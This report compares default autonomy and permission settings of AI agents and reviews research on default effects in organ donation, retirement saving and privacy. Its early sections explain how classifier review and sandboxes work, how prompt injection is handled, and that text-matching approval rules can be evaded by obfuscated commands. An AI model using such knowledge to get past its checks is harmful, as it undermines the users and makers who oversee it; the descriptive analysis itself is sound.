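# Default autonomy settings and who decides the risk of AI agents

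## What a default autonomy setting is

An AI agent is an AI system that answers questions and also takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Every agent comes with a default autonomy setting, which is the level of independence it has unless the user changes it.

If a programmer installs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in late 2026 and types in a task without opening any settings, the session starts in what Anthropic calls auto mode. The agent can read files and edit almost everything in the project folder without any check. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews most of its other actions, especially shell commands, and allows or blocks them while the programmer does something else. Under the classifier's default rules, the agent may install the software packages the project declares, send the passwords in the project's configuration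 file to the services they belong to, and push its work to the main branch of the project's repository. The rules block it from deploying to production, mass-deleting cloud storage, or downloading a script and immediately running it.

If the programmer had picked Codex, OpenAI's rival agent, it would also have edited files and run commands inside the folder without asking, but it would have asked before running anything that needs the internet. Two people who assign the same task to these two agents and leave the settings alone therefore grant different permissions without choosing to.

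### Five presets in one

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as a model working in a loop. The model makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and adjusts, until it finishes or has to consult a person. It works with a harness (its instructions and guardrails), a set of tools, and an environment, meaning the product it runs in and the files, websites and systems it can reach. An agent that files travel expenses might have a harness that forbids it to submit a claim without confirmation. Without access to the expense software, it could read a receipt but not file the claim. The default autonomy setting is part of the harness, tools and environment, so a maker can change it without changing the model.

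A default autonomy setting combines five presets: which actions need approval, what the agent can access, who reviews its actions, how long an approval lasts, and what happens after a refusal.

A permission prompt asks the user to approve or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Under an ask-first default, the agent asks before each action that changes something. Claude Code's Manual mode works this way, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what runs without asking in that mode as "Reads only". Under a boundary default, which Codex starts with, the agent acts freely inside a defined workspace and asks before going beyond it. Editing a file in the workspace therefore triggers a prompt in Manual mode but not in Codex.

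A sandbox limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what a command can do once it runs, from the approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask. The operating system enforces Codex's sandbox. Without a sandbox, approval rules have to recognise risky commands by their text, which is weak protection. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls such rules in GitHub Copilot, the agent in the code editor VS Code, "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", because an obfuscated command can get past them.

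An agent's reach also includes the accounts it can use. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, needs connections to a user's email, calendar, financial and health apps, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). It runs on an isolated machine in the cloud and pays with single-use card numbers, so it never holds the real card details. Isolating the machine only partly limits what the agent could do with a person's inbox.

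An autonomy setting determines whether the user, a model or nobody reviews an agent's actions before they run. Claude in Chrome, a browser agent, offers all three options in a menu, and Anthropic labels them Manual, Auto and Skip. In automated review, a separate model approves or blocks the agent's actions. Actions run unchecked in a no-review mode.

Automated review works differently in different products. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the Codex version as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same, and the reviewing model reviews only the requests that would otherwise have gone to the user. Claude Code's auto mode does not require a sandbox, though the user can add one, so it relies more on the classifier being right. OpenAI's reviewer receives the conversation and relevant tool outputs. Anthropic strips tool results from the requests that Claude Code itself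 sends to the classifier, so that hostile text in a file or on a web page cannot manipulate the classifier directly. This defends against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads), but it gives the classifier less context.

An approval may apply once or to later actions too. When a user of Claude Code answers a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves an allow rule, which lets a kind of action run without a prompt. The rule applies to every later session in the same repository, whereas a standing approval for file edits ends with the session. The rule can also cover more than the command that prompted it. In Anthropic's example, approving a test run also approves the same command with any other arguments. Copilot makes "Allow Once" the default button and puts the longer-lasting options in a dropdown. A user who chooses lasting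 approvals can gradually move away from the preset without opening the settings.

What happens after a refusal depends on whether it came from the user or an automated check. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a bare "No" from the user stops the agent's turn, while a "No" with a comment gives the agent the reason and lets it continue. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and may try another approach. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Under automated review, Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

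A default setting also has to specify what happens when the user doesn't answer a prompt. For example, if the agent tries to delete the user's entire home directory, a terminal session in auto mode still shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and it blocks the deletion if the user doesn't answer in time.

### Defaults in late 2026

The ChatGPT desktop app adds a step for users who want to leave its default. According to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, the boundary default is labeled "Ask for approval" and is always available. Automated review and full access, which lets the agent edit any file on the computer and use the network without approval, appear in the permissions menu only after the user enables them in the general settings. The user must then select the mode separately. In Claude Code, by contrast, one key combination switches from auto mode to Manual,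 and a few presses of the same keys switch back, with no confirmation in between.

Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety*, on the company's coding agent Agentforce Vibes, calls the mode "Run safe defaults" the recommended starting point but does not describe it as preselected. The table therefore includes it as a recommendation, which is weaker than a preset. The entry for Muse is based on press coverage of the launch, and the other entries are based on the makers' own documentation.

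| Product | Source and date | Runs without review | Goes to a reviewer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (terminal and VS Code) | Anthropic, 24 November 2026 | Most reads; most edits in the project folder | Most shell commands and network operations | A second model, then the user after repeated blocks |
| Codex (terminal and code editors) | OpenAI, 26 May 2026 | Reads, edits and commands in the workspace | Edits outside the workspace; commands that need the network | The user |
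| ChatGPT desktop app | OpenAI, 3 September 2026 | Reads, edits and routine commands in the workspace | Internet use; anything beyond the workspace | The user |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Microsoft, 18 November 2026 | Common read-only commands | Risky commands such as deletions; other actions without prior approval | The user |
| Muse | SiliconANGLE, 8 September 2026 | Outgoing actions that match an existing policy | Outgoing actions with no matching policy | The user |
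| Agentforce Vibes (recommended mode) | Salesforce, 26 July 2026 | Reads; shell commands on an approved list | File edits, other commands, tools that write data | The user |

The Codex row is the oldest of those for coding agents, but Microsoft still described Codex's default in the same terms in November.

The default can vary even when the user has changed no settings. Claude Code starts in Manual mode if the model is too old for auto mode or the organisation has a configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. It also starts in Manual mode when a script launches it, and then denies any action that needs approval and has none. Codex recommends read-only access in a folder without version control, presumably because the user could not easily undo a bad edit there. Copilot runs every tool call without confirmation if the user has it work in a separate copy of the project (a "worktree"),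 so the same person may get prompts in only some windows.

Organisations can override all this through managed settings, which an administrator fixes for the members. A company can make Manual the starting mode of Claude Code, or remove auto mode and the no-review mode.

The setting names are confusing. In Claude Code's configuration files, the value `default` still means Manual mode, although Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch to automated review in August.

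### Autonomy as a decision

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper argues that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability and environment. For example, a highly capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the tools available to the agent. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

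Their scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user. To show that the levels do not depend on capability, they keep the model, the tools, the computer and the request fixed (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and vary only the division of labour:

- As an operator, the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a page.
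- As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan, splits the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time.
- As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads, and can no longer take over directly.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it needs a password, gets stuck or wants a signature on something consequential.
- As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

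The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, on which higher levels of autonomy become reachable as AI systems grow more general. Anthropic's practice partly supports this link between capability and autonomy, since the company does not offer auto mode on its older models. But capability at most limits how much autonomy a default setting can allow. In September 2026, according to Anthropic's table, Claude Code started in auto mode for Pro subscribers and in Manual mode for Enterprise customers. The program was the same, but Anthropic had chosen different defaults for the two groups.

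Other frameworks have adopted the five levels, including *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the agents that organisations build for themselves and calls for more rigorous governance controls at the higher levels. However, the scale is too coarse to describe defaults on its own. It measures how much the user takes part, so it places automated review close to a no-review mode because the user is mostly absent from both, even though automated review includes a check. It also doesn't record what the agent can access.

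An approval prompt protects people only to the extent that users sometimes refuse. Feng and colleagues list how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question. They compare two agents that might earn money on their own. One can do it without the user, and the other fails only because it needs the user's approval. A capability test would rate the second agent as safer, but they write that the risks are similar if the user would grant the approval with a click.

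The same doubt applies to the setting as a whole. A user's exposure is the harm they can expect over a period, given the setting, the tasks and what the agent can reach. Some users are default-takers, who keep whichever setting is preset, so the maker's choice decides their setting. Because all the products in the table let users change how much the agent does unasked, keeping the preset could be taken as consent to the exposure that comes with it, but default-takers would have appeared to consent to a riskier or safer preset just the same. An active choice, in which there is no preset and the user must pick a setting before starting, would at least make them state a preference, but none of these makers describes one as its standard setup. This leaves open whether the maker's preset or the user's consent decides how much risk most users carry.

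## What organ donation, retirement and privacy studies found about defaults

The belief that most people keep whatever is preset comes largely from research outside computing. Since the early 2000s, economists and psychologists have compared opt-in rules, which include people only if they sign up, with opt-out rules, which include people unless they object. The differences can be very large. But many of these studies measured the choice recorded in a register, payroll system or web form. Fewer measured outcomes, such as organs transplanted or money still in the account years later, and defaults can affect these much less than they affect recorded choices.

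### Organ donation

The standard example of a default effect comes from a 2003 study by the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. They first asked 161 people in an online experiment whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where residents were not donors unless they signed up, another imagined a state where residents were donors unless they objected, and a third had to choose with no preset. Changing the preset took one mouse click. When the preset was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when it was to donate and 79% when there was none.

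Most people in the group without a preset, who had to answer the question, were willing to donate. The opt-out preset led to roughly the same result as this free choice, while the opt-in preset cut the number of donors almost in half.

Johnson and Goldstein then compared 11 European countries. In the four with opt-in laws, they counted the people who had signed up, from 4.25% in Denmark to 27.5% in the Netherlands. In the seven with opt-out laws, they counted everyone who had not objected, which gave 85.9% in Sweden and 98% or more in the other six. To raise its figure, the Netherlands had created a national register in 1998 and sent out more than 12 million letters in a country of 15.8 million people, but the consent rate did not change.

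Under this way of counting, people who haven't registered a choice are donors in Austria and non-donors in Germany, even if they have never thought about organ donation. The percentages therefore mostly show how few people in either kind of country register a choice.

The same paper also estimated how many people actually became donors after death, and found a much smaller difference. Using data from 1991 to 2001 and controlling for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein found that opt-out laws were associated with an increase from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million inhabitants, or 16%. An analysis of 1999 data by Gimbel and colleagues, which included more of Eastern Europe, put the increase at 56%. By comparison, the share of people counted as consenting was about six times as high in the opt-out countries. Later writers have sometimes confused the two measures.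 Keller (2011), for example, cites Johnson and Goldstein as showing that "organ donation rates" are over four times higher when the law assumes consent.

Someone who has agreed to donate may still not become a donor. O'Neill, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales*, give the usual reasons: the family objects, the patient does not die within the time that allows donation, or the organs prove unsuitable. They cite a study in which fewer than 20% of eligible patients went on to donate.

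In England, relatives can override a patient's registered decision to donate organs. *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* (Rees, Mclaughlin and colleagues, 2024), which studied the consent documents of England and Spain, reports that England's organ donor register has no legal force. Staff question the family even if the patient had signed up. Some relatives learn of the registration only then, because people can join the register while applying for a driving licence or a shop's loyalty card. If the register holds no decision and staff can't reach any relatives, the guidance advises against going ahead, although the law presumes consent.

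Spain and England both presume consent, but in 2022 Spain had 46.7 deceased donors per million inhabitants and England had 20.1. Consent rates were 84% in Spain and 65% in England. Rees and colleagues point to other differences between the two systems. For example, Spanish hospitals can admit a patient to intensive care purely for donation, and the Spanish consent forms they examined are one or two pages long, while the English form is seven. A comparison of documents can't establish how much each difference contributes, but an opt-out law alone can't explain the gap.

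England introduced its opt-out law in May 2020, but three years later there was no sign of the increase in family consent that the law was supposed to bring. In April to June 2019, 68.3% of the families whom staff approached about an eligible donor consented. O'Neill and colleagues found that the rate was 63.2% in the same months of 2023. The fall does not show that the law backfired, because Covid-19 disrupted hospitals for much of the time in between. In Wales, which had switched in 2015 and did not change its default again, consent fell even more over the same period, from 63.6% to 56.3%.

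International comparisons are more favourable to opt-out laws. *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates* (Shepherd, O'Carroll and Ferguson, 2014) analysed data from 48 countries for 2000 to 2012. Opt-out countries had 14.24 deceased donors per million inhabitants, compared with 9.98 in opt-in countries. They had fewer living donors (5.49 against 9.36 per million) but still transplanted more kidneys in total.

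Shepherd and colleagues left out countries that changed their law during the period, so they were comparing countries that may differ in many other ways. They adjusted for several of these differences, including income, hospital beds and road deaths. They also tried to isolate the effect of the law with instrumental variables, a technique that relies on factors linked to the outcome only through the law. One of the factors they used was how much a country's people volunteer and give to charity. That could easily affect organ donation directly, which would undermine the technique.

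*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) studied six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 and 18 that kept opt-in. It compared the change in donor rates after each switch with the change over the same years in the countries that had not switched. This design, called difference-in-differences, controls for any lasting difference between countries, such as religion. The table gives the estimates in donors per million inhabitants, and an asterisk marks those that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

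| Country | Switch to opt-out | Effect on deceased donors | Effect on living donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | January 2005 | −0.67 | −3.83 |
| Argentina | December 2005 | +5.22* | −4.90 |
| Wales | December 2015 | +4.92* | −3.64 |
| England | May 2020 | −3.25* | −7.41* |
| Netherlands | July 2020 | +1.61 | −2.20* |
| Scotland | March 2021 | −0.56 | −5.55* |
| Average | | +1.21 | −4.59* |

The number of deceased donors rose by 7% on average, which could easily be due to chance, and the number of living donors fell by 29%. Together, the two effects come to 3.38 fewer donors per million, which is not statistically significant either. The number of donors is also an imperfect guide to the number of transplants, because a deceased donor provides about 1.5 to 1.8 usable kidneys on average and a living donor provides one.

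The fall in living donors is less certain than the average suggests. All six estimates are negative, but only those for the three countries that switched in 2020 or 2021 are individually significant. O'Neill and colleagues cite research showing that the pandemic cut living kidney transplants especially sharply in Europe. The method removes the pandemic disruption shared with the comparison countries, but it would not remove any extra disruption in Britain or the Netherlands.

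Güntürkün and colleagues propose that people feel less need to donate while alive if they think an opt-out law has solved the organ shortage. Their survey of 435 people in Germany and Austria fits this explanation. The Austrians, who live under an opt-out law, were less willing than the Germans to give an organ to a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger, but just as willing to give one to a close relative.

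A review of the earlier research, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), had already treated presumed consent as one factor among many. It recommended that governments also invest in the health services that recover and transplant organs.

### Retirement saving

The evidence on retirement saving is cleaner, because an employer changes its rule on a known date and payroll records show what each worker did. Most of it concerns the American 401(k), a workplace plan into which employees pay a share of their salary, often with a matching contribution from their employer.

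Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large company that had begun to enrol new employees automatically in its retirement plan. Among employees hired under the new rule, 86% were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired earlier, who had to sign up. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 49% of employees would have saved under either rule and 14% would have stayed out regardless. Participation depended on the default only for the remaining 37%, the default-takers, so even this very large effect involved fewer than half of the employees.

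The preset also influenced how much people saved and how they invested it. Madrian and Shea found that many automatically enrolled participants kept both the preset contribution rate and the preset fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. *For Better or for Worse*, which used records from three large firms, found that about 80% of participants at first accepted both a contribution of 2% or 3% of salary and a low-risk fund, and half still had both after three years. Some of them would presumably have saved more if they had signed up on their own, so automatic enrolment may have lowered their saving while it raised participation.

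People are less likely to keep a default that suits them badly. Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a retirement plan that preset contributions at 12% of income, even though the employer matched only contributions above that level. After a year, 25% of employees were still at the preset rate, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. Those who stayed tended to be the employees who could least afford it, with incomes about a third lower than their contribution rate would otherwise predict.

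The default's effect on participation also shrinks over time. In a chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, about 25% of employees who had to sign up for themselves were in the plan after one month, 55% after two months, and 80% after 20 months. Many of the employees who seemed to have accepted the default in the first month were just slow to sign up.

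In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues estimated how much extra saving remains in the long run. Several of them had written early papers on automatic enrolment. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (the contribution rises every year unless the employee opts out), or both. They compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before.

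For each employee they calculated a balance month by month, as a fraction of annual salary:

bₜ = 1.05^(1/12) · bₜ₋₁ + cₜ(1 + mₜv)/12

Here b is the balance, c the employee's contribution rate, m the employer's match, and v the share of the match that the employee has worked long enough to keep. The first term adds investment returns at a constant 5% a year, so that stock market swings don't affect the comparison. An employee who contributes 6% with a 50% match saves 9% of salary a year if they keep the whole match, but 6% if they leave too early to keep any of it. Choi and colleagues then subtracted withdrawals and converted the final balance into the constant contribution rate that would have produced it.

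A calculation in the style of the early papers gave an average effect of 2.6% of income across the nine firms. It used only the first year of employment, ignored withdrawals and assumed that 85% of employees accept automatic escalation. The full calculation gave 0.6%, or $300 a year instead of $1,300 for someone who earns $50,000. According to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*, the estimate for automatic enrolment alone fell from 2.2% to 0.6%. At firms that introduced automatic enrolment and escalation together, it fell from 3.5% to 0.8%, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*.

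Several things reduce the effect of automatic enrolment on retirement savings. Employees who aren't automatically enrolled raise their contributions faster and close much of the gap with those who are. Many people change jobs before the employer's match is fully theirs, and those who leave withdraw 42% of the money in their accounts as cash. If the balance was under $1,000, the employer could close the account and send a cheque without asking the employee.

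Employees also opt out of escalation much more often than earlier work suggested. The 85% figure came from research that mostly counted who had opted out before the first scheduled increase, so an employee could count as having accepted escalation without ever contributing more. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions went up. In a larger sample of 21 plans, an average of 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.

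These results come from only nine firms, and the long-run figure assumes that people who leave a firm join another with the same kind of plan and behave as they did before. Acceptance of escalation was higher, at around 60%, among the clients of Vanguard, a large plan administrator. When Choi and colleagues used Vanguard's rates, the estimated effect of introducing both features rose only to 1.1% of income. However, their estimate leaves out debt, and they cite a study in which extra unsecured borrowing offset about 20% of the pension savings that automatic enrolment created.

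The estimated effect on saving shrank because the paper followed employees' contributions, job changes and withdrawals over several years, not only their first year. The paper leaves intact the finding that automatic enrolment greatly increases participation, and Choi told InvestmentNews that the effects on saving are still positive. Some critics of behavioural research took the paper as a major defeat. The blog post *The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025) quotes one reader's summary, "The crown jewel of the Nudge literature finds its effect cut by 76%", which is fair for the amount saved.

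### Privacy choices

The best-known privacy study, by Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), examined consent to e-mail marketing. Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024), in *Framing the Default*, explain that the researchers varied which answer was preset and whether the question was worded positively or negatively ("DO NOT send me…"). Both affected how many people agreed, and their effects were additive. A later replication reproduced the effect of the wording but not that of the preset.

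Web forms often change the preset and the wording at once. If people have to tick a box to refuse e-mails, consent is the preset and the wording is negative, so a high consent rate could be due to either.

Chandrashekar and Fillon ran their own experiment on the two features, with 1,072 Americans and choices unrelated to privacy. Participants compared a job that paid $600 a week and gave 20 days of paid vacation with one that paid $630 and gave 10. Some had no preset, while others imagined that they already held one of the jobs. The researchers asked some participants which job they would choose and others which they would reject. A second question, about two medications, had the same structure. The wording strongly affected answers to both questions, but the preset had only a limited effect on the choice of job and none on the choice of medication.

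Because the choices were hypothetical, keeping the preset saved participants no real effort. The experiment could therefore miss much of what happens when people have to search a settings menu. Effort may matter more for cookie notices, which usually make accepting everything easier than going through the categories. Giuliani, Cannito and colleagues (2022), in *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior*, suggest this explanation but call it speculation.

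The privacy evidence is weaker than the evidence from retirement saving, but it is useful for thinking about software because the default can take effect immediately. Once someone submits a form with the consent box still ticked, the company can start sending e-mails without a relative's agreement and without any obstacle comparable to a change of job.

### The average effect and publication bias

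Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined the published studies of defaults in a meta-analysis. Chandrashekar and Fillon report the average effect as 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Under a common conversion for yes-or-no choices, making an option the default would then raise the share of people who pick it from 50% to about 77%.

The same conversion gives an effect of about 1.0 for both Johnson and Goldstein's experiment (42% against 82%) and Madrian and Shea's enrolment figures (49% against 86%). These two most famous examples therefore show larger effects than the average default, and it would be a mistake to assume that an agent's preset has an effect that large.

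The confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect, but effects in individual studies vary much more widely. Chandrashekar and Fillon list several studies that found no effect and two in which the opt-out version did worse than the opt-in version, one on consent to HPV vaccination and one on preventive health appointments. According to Giuliani and colleagues, Jachimowicz and colleagues recommend comparing a default with what people in the same population would choose without one. Few studies can make this comparison as directly as Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, which included a group with no default.

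The average may also be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect than studies that find none. Researchers have disputed how much this bias matters for nudges in general, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled studies of many kinds of nudge and concluded that they work on average. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data that year and argued that no evidence of an average effect remained after correcting for publication bias.

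It isn't clear how much of this criticism applies to defaults, because we can learn little about presets from an average that also covers reminders and labels. Choi and colleagues describe work by DellaVigna and Linos, who found that nudges by government teams had smaller effects than those in academic journals and attributed 60–70% of the difference to publication bias. But DellaVigna and Linos excluded nudges that change a default. Their result is a reason to distrust the exact figure of 0.68, though it doesn't provide a corrected one.

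Researchers have repeatedly found the jump in 401(k) participation in the records of different employers, so publication bias is a less plausible explanation for it. Publication bias is a bigger concern for small experiments with hypothetical choices, including those on privacy.

### From recorded choice to outcome

The effect of a default depends partly on what still has to happen after the choice is recorded. In the study of preventive health appointments, people who had to opt in were more likely to turn up than people who had to opt out. It is easy to leave an appointment someone else made on the calendar and then miss it. A clinic that counted only bookings could conclude that the opt-out system worked well.

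For an AI agent, the recorded choice is the autonomy setting, and the outcome is the harm the agent does or avoids. The setting takes effect more directly than an entry in a donor register. If a programmer leaves Codex on its preset, the software applies that preset to the next command without anyone else's agreement. The default is therefore likely to strongly influence what the agent may do.

A default only partly determines the risk of harm, which also depends on the agent's tasks and what it can access. Two people who keep the same default can face very different risks if one uses the agent to tidy up a hobby project and the other gives it access to a company's customer records. The share of users who keep a default therefore doesn't measure how much of their risk the default determines.

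That share can also change quickly. Employees join a retirement plan once and can then forget about it, but automatic contribution increases come every year, and fewer employees accept them each time. An ask-first default prompts users far more often, possibly several times in one task. Data from the day of installation could therefore make such a default look much more durable than it is.

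## Why people keep a default and when they leave it

How long a default lasts depends on why people keep it. If changing it takes too much effort, a simpler settings menu will make them more likely to change it. If they have forgotten about it, a reminder might be enough. Researchers have studied four main causes: effort (which people put off), inattention, the belief that the preset is a recommendation, and the habit of judging every other option against the preset one. Each can keep a user on an unsuitable setting. Effort and inattention are also reasons to expect users to abandon an agent sooner if it keeps asking permission than if it rarely asks.

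### Effort and procrastination

Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, tested several of these causes on 949 employees of Roshan, an Afghan mobile phone operator. They gave each employee a savings account linked to their salary. The default contribution was 5% of salary for a random half of them and zero for the rest. Each employee also had an equal chance of a 0%, 25% or 50% bonus on what they saved over six months. Anyone could choose a different rate, up to 10%, by contacting human resources in person, by phone or by text message.

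After two months, employees with the 5% preset were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving. A 50% bonus had about the same effect. Among employees who were offered that bonus but had a preset of zero, 39% were still saving nothing and so were forgoing the bonus.

Contacting human resources was easy and most employees knew how the account worked, but deciding how much to save seems to have been harder. When researchers texted employees their current rate and the number to call, only 2.7% changed their rate. Other employees were assigned to a phone consultation, in which staff offered to calculate what they would have at different rates. Most of them also kept their rate, but 11.5% switched. Of the 54 who switched, 47 had asked for help with the calculation. Because employees chose whether to ask, this doesn't prove that the arithmetic was the obstacle.

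Blumenstock and colleagues attribute much of the remaining effect to procrastination. They measured each employee's present bias, the extra weight a person gives to immediate costs and rewards, and found that more present-biased employees were more likely to stay at the default. In their model, switching today is worth βv − c and switching later is worth βv − βc, where v is the reward, which always comes later, c is the effort of switching, and β is below 1 for a present-biased person. Switching later looks better to such a person because they discount future effort. If they don't realise that they will feel the same way tomorrow, they can put off switching indefinitely.

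Waiting also has a price. Suppose that each day of delay loses a saving of s. The model then implies that switching today beats switching tomorrow only if

s > c(1 − β)/β

Someone with β = 0.67, the tenth percentile in the Afghan sample, will switch today only if a single day's saving is at least about half the effort of switching. A programmer who could set up a sandbox in 30 minutes and avoid an expected loss of two minutes a day would recover the setup time in 15 days. But with this β, the programmer would start today only if the sandbox saved almost 15 minutes a day, so they would keep planning to do it tomorrow.

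A procrastinator responds to the loss from waiting one more day, even if the loss over a year is much larger. Choi, Laibson and colleagues draw a related conclusion about retirement plans in *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults*. A default far from the rate an employee wants can leave that employee better off, because a procrastinator opts out of a bad default sooner. A slightly unsuitable default could do more damage over time because it never gives anyone a strong reason to act today.

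### Inattention

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied people who could easily change a setting but might not think to. They recruited American desktop users, almost all of whom used Google, and tracked their searches with a browser extension.

Researchers offered one group $10 to make Bing their default search engine for two days, with no further instructions after that, and 81% accepted. Of those who switched, 66% were still using Bing after a week and 46% after two months. When the researchers later asked some of those who had stayed why they had done so, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing.

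Another group was paid to use Bing for two weeks and then had to choose a search engine. Two weeks after choosing, Bing's share of searches in this group was 22%, compared with 40% in the two-day group, which was not asked to choose again. The groups also differed in how long they had used Bing and in how much some members were paid, but the gap suggests that many people in the two-day group were using a search engine they would not have picked. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to the results and estimated that switching costs were negligible and that 34% of users never paid attention to the setting.

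Defaults also affect what people know about the alternatives. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine without paying them to try Bing, 1.2% chose Bing. Of those who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it when they had to choose afterwards. Most of those who kept it and answered the exit survey said it was better than they had expected. Someone who has only used an agent that asks before every change may likewise misjudge how well automated review works. Someone who started with automated review may also never learn what they would have caught if the agent had asked first.

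### The default as advice

People may also keep a default because they think whoever chose it knew best. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving and concluded that default effects arise partly because policymakers' choice of default can reveal their attitudes. Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, give the example of the Kansas Board of Education, which changed sex education classes from opt-out to opt-in. Parents could reasonably take this as a sign of what the board thought of the classes.

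*Is Susceptibility to Default Effects Associated with Age?* (Nolte and Loeckenhoff, 2021), a survey experiment with 500 Americans, supports this explanation. Each participant saw one scenario with 15 features already selected and another with none selected. People were more susceptible to the preselection if they saw it as an endorsement or found it easier to accept. Older people were not more susceptible, although the researchers had expected them to be.

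However, a default can have a large effect even when people don't take it as advice. At Roshan, employees knew the company had assigned the contribution rates by lottery. Only 6 of the 472 employees in one comparison actively chose the 5% rate the company had preset for others, and most of those who opted in chose the 10% maximum. The default still changed participation by 40 percentage points.

Implied advice may matter more for AI agents than it did for these savings accounts, because the maker knows much more than the user about how often the agent makes mistakes. A user could take a default of automated review as a sign that the maker has tested it and considers it safe, or an ask-first default as a warning that the agent needs supervision. Either interpretation gives the user a reason to keep the default.

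### The default as a reference point

Even someone who pays attention and ignores any implied advice may judge the options differently because one is preset. They may treat the default as something they already have and think first about what they would lose by giving it up.

Dinner and colleagues tested this with light bulbs. Participants imagined that a contractor had fitted 18 bulbs in their home and was offering to replace them with another type without charging for labour. One type was incandescent, which was cheap but inefficient, and the other was fluorescent, which was expensive but efficient. In the first experiment, with 190 participants, 43.8% chose incandescent bulbs when these were already installed, compared with 20.2% when fluorescent bulbs were installed.

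Before choosing, the participants wrote down their thoughts about the decision. They tended to list more reasons in favour of the installed bulb, and to list them earlier. The researchers measured the order with a score between −1 and +1:

Order = 2(Mₙ − M_d)/n

M_d is the median list position of the thoughts that favour the default, Mₙ is the median list position of those that favour the alternative, and n is the total number of thoughts. If someone lists two thoughts that favour the default and then two that favour the alternative, the medians are 1.5 and 3.5 and the score is +1. People with higher scores were more likely to choose the default.

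This correlation may simply arise because people justify a choice they have already made. In a third experiment, with 126 participants, the researchers therefore controlled the order in which people listed their arguments. When participants had to list the arguments for the installed bulb first, the default changed the share choosing each bulb by 39 percentage points. When they had to start with the arguments for the other bulb, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant.

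The reversal is good evidence that the order of thoughts can cause a default effect. It is weaker evidence that this is the main cause outside the laboratory, because the samples were small and participants didn't have to use the bulbs they chose. The first two experiments found no link between implied advice and keeping the default, but they relied on participants' explanations of their own choices, which are often inaccurate.

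Users can see the same change in an agent's autonomy setting as a gain or a loss, depending on the default they start from. Someone who moves from an ask-first default to automated review gives up control over each action, while someone who moves the other way gives up speed. If people think first about what they would give up, both groups will tend to keep their default.

People also give less thought to keeping a default than to choosing the same option when there is no default. Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues (2020), in *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults*, found that people infer less about their own preferences from a default they accepted than from an option they picked, so accepting a default has less influence on their next choice. A user who has kept automated review for a month may therefore not have formed a view about it.

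### When it pays to leave

These causes fit into a simple condition. A user leaves a default when the saving they expect over the time they look ahead is greater than the one-off cost of switching plus the extra risk they think the new setting brings:

h × s > c + r

Here h is the number of days the user looks ahead, s is the expected saving per day, c is the switching cost, and r is the extra risk the user perceives over those h days, with s, c and r converted into minutes. Allcott and colleagues use a similar condition in their model of search engine choice, where an attentive user switches if the perceived advantage of the other engine, added up over future periods, exceeds the switching cost. Inattentive users in the model never make this comparison.

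If an ask-first default produces 60 prompts a day and each takes five seconds to answer, the user spends five minutes a day on prompts. If changing the setting takes one minute, the user saves four minutes on the first day. Even a user who considers only that day has reason to switch, unless they think the extra risk outweighs the time saved.

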